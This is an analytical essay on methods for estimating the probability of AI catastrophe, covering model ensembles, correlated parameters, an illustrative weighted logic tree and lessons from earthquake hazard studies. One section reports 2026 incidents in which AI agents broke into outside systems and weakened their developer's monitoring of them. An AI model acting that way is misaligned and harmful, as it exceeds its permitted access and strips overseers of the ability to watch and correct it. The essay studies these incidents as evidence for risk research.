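*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who largely agreed that the field will need many models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. For example, a model that shows whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit may be a poor guide to which safeguard would help most. The paper also suggests that an ensemble "may be the most principled and defensible path forward." It argues that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions give similar estimates, and that when the estimates differ, the differences show which assumptions matter.

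The point about differences is sound. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are similar. The paper describes an ensemble as models with "slightly different structural assumptions or parameters," and such models are especially likely to share a mistake.

Suppose four teams each build a version of the chain and get 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%. Their agreement is good evidence that a chain of this kind implies about 3%. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that a catastrophe doesn't require every step, and that the risk in that case is 35%. The overall estimate is then 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 35%, or 12.6%. Forty more teams working on the chain would make the 3% more precise but wouldn't improve the 30% or 35% estimates.

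Shared simplifications can also produce false agreement. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the connections is laborious, since ten parameters have 45 pairs. In the earlier example of two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the mean was 25% because the steps were independent. If the two steps always had the same probability, the mean would be 41%, but several models could still agree on 25% because they all assumed independence.

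Some participants also thought that many current methods give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. An average of lower bounds is still a lower bound, and two of them may agree only because they leave out about the same amount of risk.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on a ranking may matter more for decisions than agreement on the size of a risk. For example, two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same safeguard higher. But models can also produce the same ranking because they share a structure. In any model that multiplies its factors, as the cyberattack models do, a safeguard that halves the chance of success halves the damage, whatever the other numbers are, so all such models will rank it above one that cuts the number of attempts by 30%.

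Comparing models with different structures provides a real test. Suppose three independent pathways lead to catastrophe, each with a probability of about 13%, for a total of 35%. Halving the probability of one pathway lowers the total only to 30%, whereas halving the probability of one step in a required chain halves the total risk. If the same safeguard still ranked best under both structures, that agreement would be informative, especially if the modeling teams had worked without seeing each other's results.

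Jackson and colleagues cite the success of Bayesian model averaging in weather forecasting but acknowledge that forecasts of AI catastrophe, unlike weather forecasts, can't be checked against outcomes. They suggest validating parts of a model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers in a controlled trial and comparing the result with the model's estimate. Such trials could improve a model's parameters, but for now the weights on competing model structures have to come largely from judgment.

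### An illustrative tree

Suppose two expert panels consider four estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The numbers are invented to show how the method works. The panels agree on what each branch implies but weight the branches differently.

| Branch | Probability | First panel's weight | Contribution | Second panel's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of required steps | 3% | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.2 | 0.6% |
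| Many separate pathways | 35% | 0.2 | 7.0% | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| Reference class | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Unmodeled | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Total | | 1 | 9.7% | 1 | 20.2% |

The two panels' totals differ by 10.5 percentage points. The contributions from the separate pathways branch differ by the same amount, because the differences in the other three branches cancel out. This branch supplies 72% of the first panel's total, even though that panel thinks the pathways model is probably wrong, and 87% of the second panel's.

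The panels should therefore spend most of their time on that branch. Four independent pathways with a probability of 10% each would give about 34%, close to the figure in the table. But they may not be independent. If all four could happen only in the same circumstances, such as the failure of one safeguard that blocks them all, the total might be as low as 10%. The panels' estimates would then be 4.7% and 7.7%, with the same weights. Whether the pathways have a common cause is a narrower question than how likely a catastrophe is, and engineers and security specialists can investigate parts of it.

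Raising the unmodeled branch's probability from 10% to 30% would add only two points to the first panel's estimate and four to the second's. But no evidence supports either figure, and Carpenter and colleagues would doubt that analysts could imagine most of what belongs in that branch.

A logic tree usually requires that exactly one branch be true, and these branches don't meet that requirement. The chain could be one of the separate pathways, and the reference class is a method of estimation, not a claim about how AI causes harm. The weights could instead be the probability that each branch is the best available guide, as Musson proposed for earthquakes, but then the 9.7% would be the probability of catastrophe only if the best guide were also accurate.

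### Borrowing from earthquake studies

Several parts of the SSHAC process, which seismologists use to build expert-weighted trees, would also work for estimates of AI catastrophe. Proponents of the chain and of the separate pathways could argue for their models in front of evaluators who must weight both. The evaluators could document their reasons, and a review panel could follow the work from the start. The advice to hide early results would also be useful, because many experts have seen published probabilities of an AI catastrophe and may anchor on them.

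The cyberattack study had some of these features, including a moderated discussion between two rounds of estimates. But its nine experts supplied numbers for a structure that the researchers had already built. Under SSHAC, the evaluators would also have decided which structures belonged in the model. That would have taken more of their already scarce time.

Other parts depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. Seismologists who disagree about a fault can settle some disputes in a workshop with evidence such as recordings of large earthquakes elsewhere. They also belong to a fairly well-defined profession. An evaluator trying to represent the informed view of AI risk would first have to decide how far to include machine-learning researchers, security specialists, forecasters and economists. Under SSHAC's original rule for outliers, the weight of an unsupported minority view would depend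 on whom the organizers counted.

Time is another obstacle. The most elaborate earthquake studies took three to four years, and the hazard barely changed in the meantime. Participants in the 2026 workshop wanted important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, to trigger a revision. A standing panel could revise its estimates more easily than one formed for a single study, though its members might become attached to their earlier estimates.

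SSHAC also expects every evaluator to see the same data. AI developers hold much of the relevant data and have commercial reasons to present the risk as small, and publishing details of a possible attack could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues suggest publishing a model's general structure and giving the sensitive parameters only to trusted technical bodies. That seems a reasonable compromise, but it leaves outsiders less able to challenge the numbers. They also report interest in an assessment body like the IPCC, along with a warning that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure.

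### What the 2026 incidents change

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its AI agents broke into outside computer systems or weakened the company's monitoring of those agents. These incidents are relevant to the illustrative tree only if some of its branches made them more likely than others did.

Both the chain and the separate pathways include AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, so we would expect such incidents under either. The branches differ mainly in how many other things must go wrong before a catastrophe, and the incidents provide less evidence about that. Past technologies also had many small accidents, so the incidents aren't very surprising even under the reference class. Suppose, generously, that the branches gave them the following probabilities.

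| Branch | Probability of such incidents | First panel's new weight | Second panel's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of required steps | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Many separate pathways | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Reference class | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Unmodeled | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The first panel's estimate rises from 9.7% to 12.3% and the second's from 20.2% to 23.1%. The panels disagree about as much as before because their priors dominate the results, as usually happens when the evidence is weak.

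The incidents might have more effect on the estimate within a branch. If they persuaded both panels that one step of the chain was twice as likely as they had thought, the chain's estimate would rise from 3% to 6%, adding 1.5 points to the first panel's original estimate and 0.6 to the second's. Details of the incidents could also help to distinguish between the branches. Several unrelated causes, each getting past a different safeguard, would favor separate pathways, while repeated failures that all stopped at the same later safeguard would favor the chain.

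Any such update requires care because nobody stated beforehand how probable the incidents were under each model, so supporters of each branch can now claim to have expected them. Companies also choose what to look for and what to disclose, so a rise in reports may partly reflect better monitoring.

The nine cyberattack models do not cover these incidents, because each model begins with a human attacker who uses AI. This limit on their scope was deliberate. But adding up their results to estimate the total cyber risk from AI would leave out attacks that an AI agent starts without a human attacker.

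### Useful disagreement or dressed-up guesses

The objection to estimating the probability of AI catastrophe this way is that it turns guesses into a number that looks like a measurement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its odds from experience. The usual reference classes are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and the essay argues that none of them helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to the 1% branch in the tree, and it also applies to the other branches, since nobody has counted how often a chain of this kind runs to its end.

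Averaging doesn't resolve the objection, because an average of four guesses with guessed weights is also a guess. Writing it as 9.7% suggests a precision that no part of the calculation has. A policymaker who sees only that figure would know less than one who also hears the reasons behind the 3% and 35% estimates. Lohn's brief for CSET recommends other ways of reporting uncertainty partly for this reason.

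These methods can be useful even if the total they produce is inaccurate. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find where they disagree, which they can't do with qualitative assessments alone. The two panels began with totals of 9.7% and 20.2% and could trace the gap to one branch, and then to the question of whether its pathways have a common cause. Similarly, critics could locate Cotra's mistake because the forecast for algorithms was a separate input, whereas a median date of 2052 alone would have given them nothing to check.

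Both verdicts seem right about different uses. Someone deciding what to study next can learn from the tree even if every number in it is rough, because the pathways branch would dominate under a wide range of weights. A rule that banned any AI system with a catastrophe risk above 10% would need much more precise numbers. The first panel, with an estimate of 9.7%, would approve a system that the second, with an estimate of 20.2%, would forbid. If the first panel moved one percentage point of weight from the chain to the separate pathways, its estimate would rise to 10.02%, and it would have to forbid the system too.
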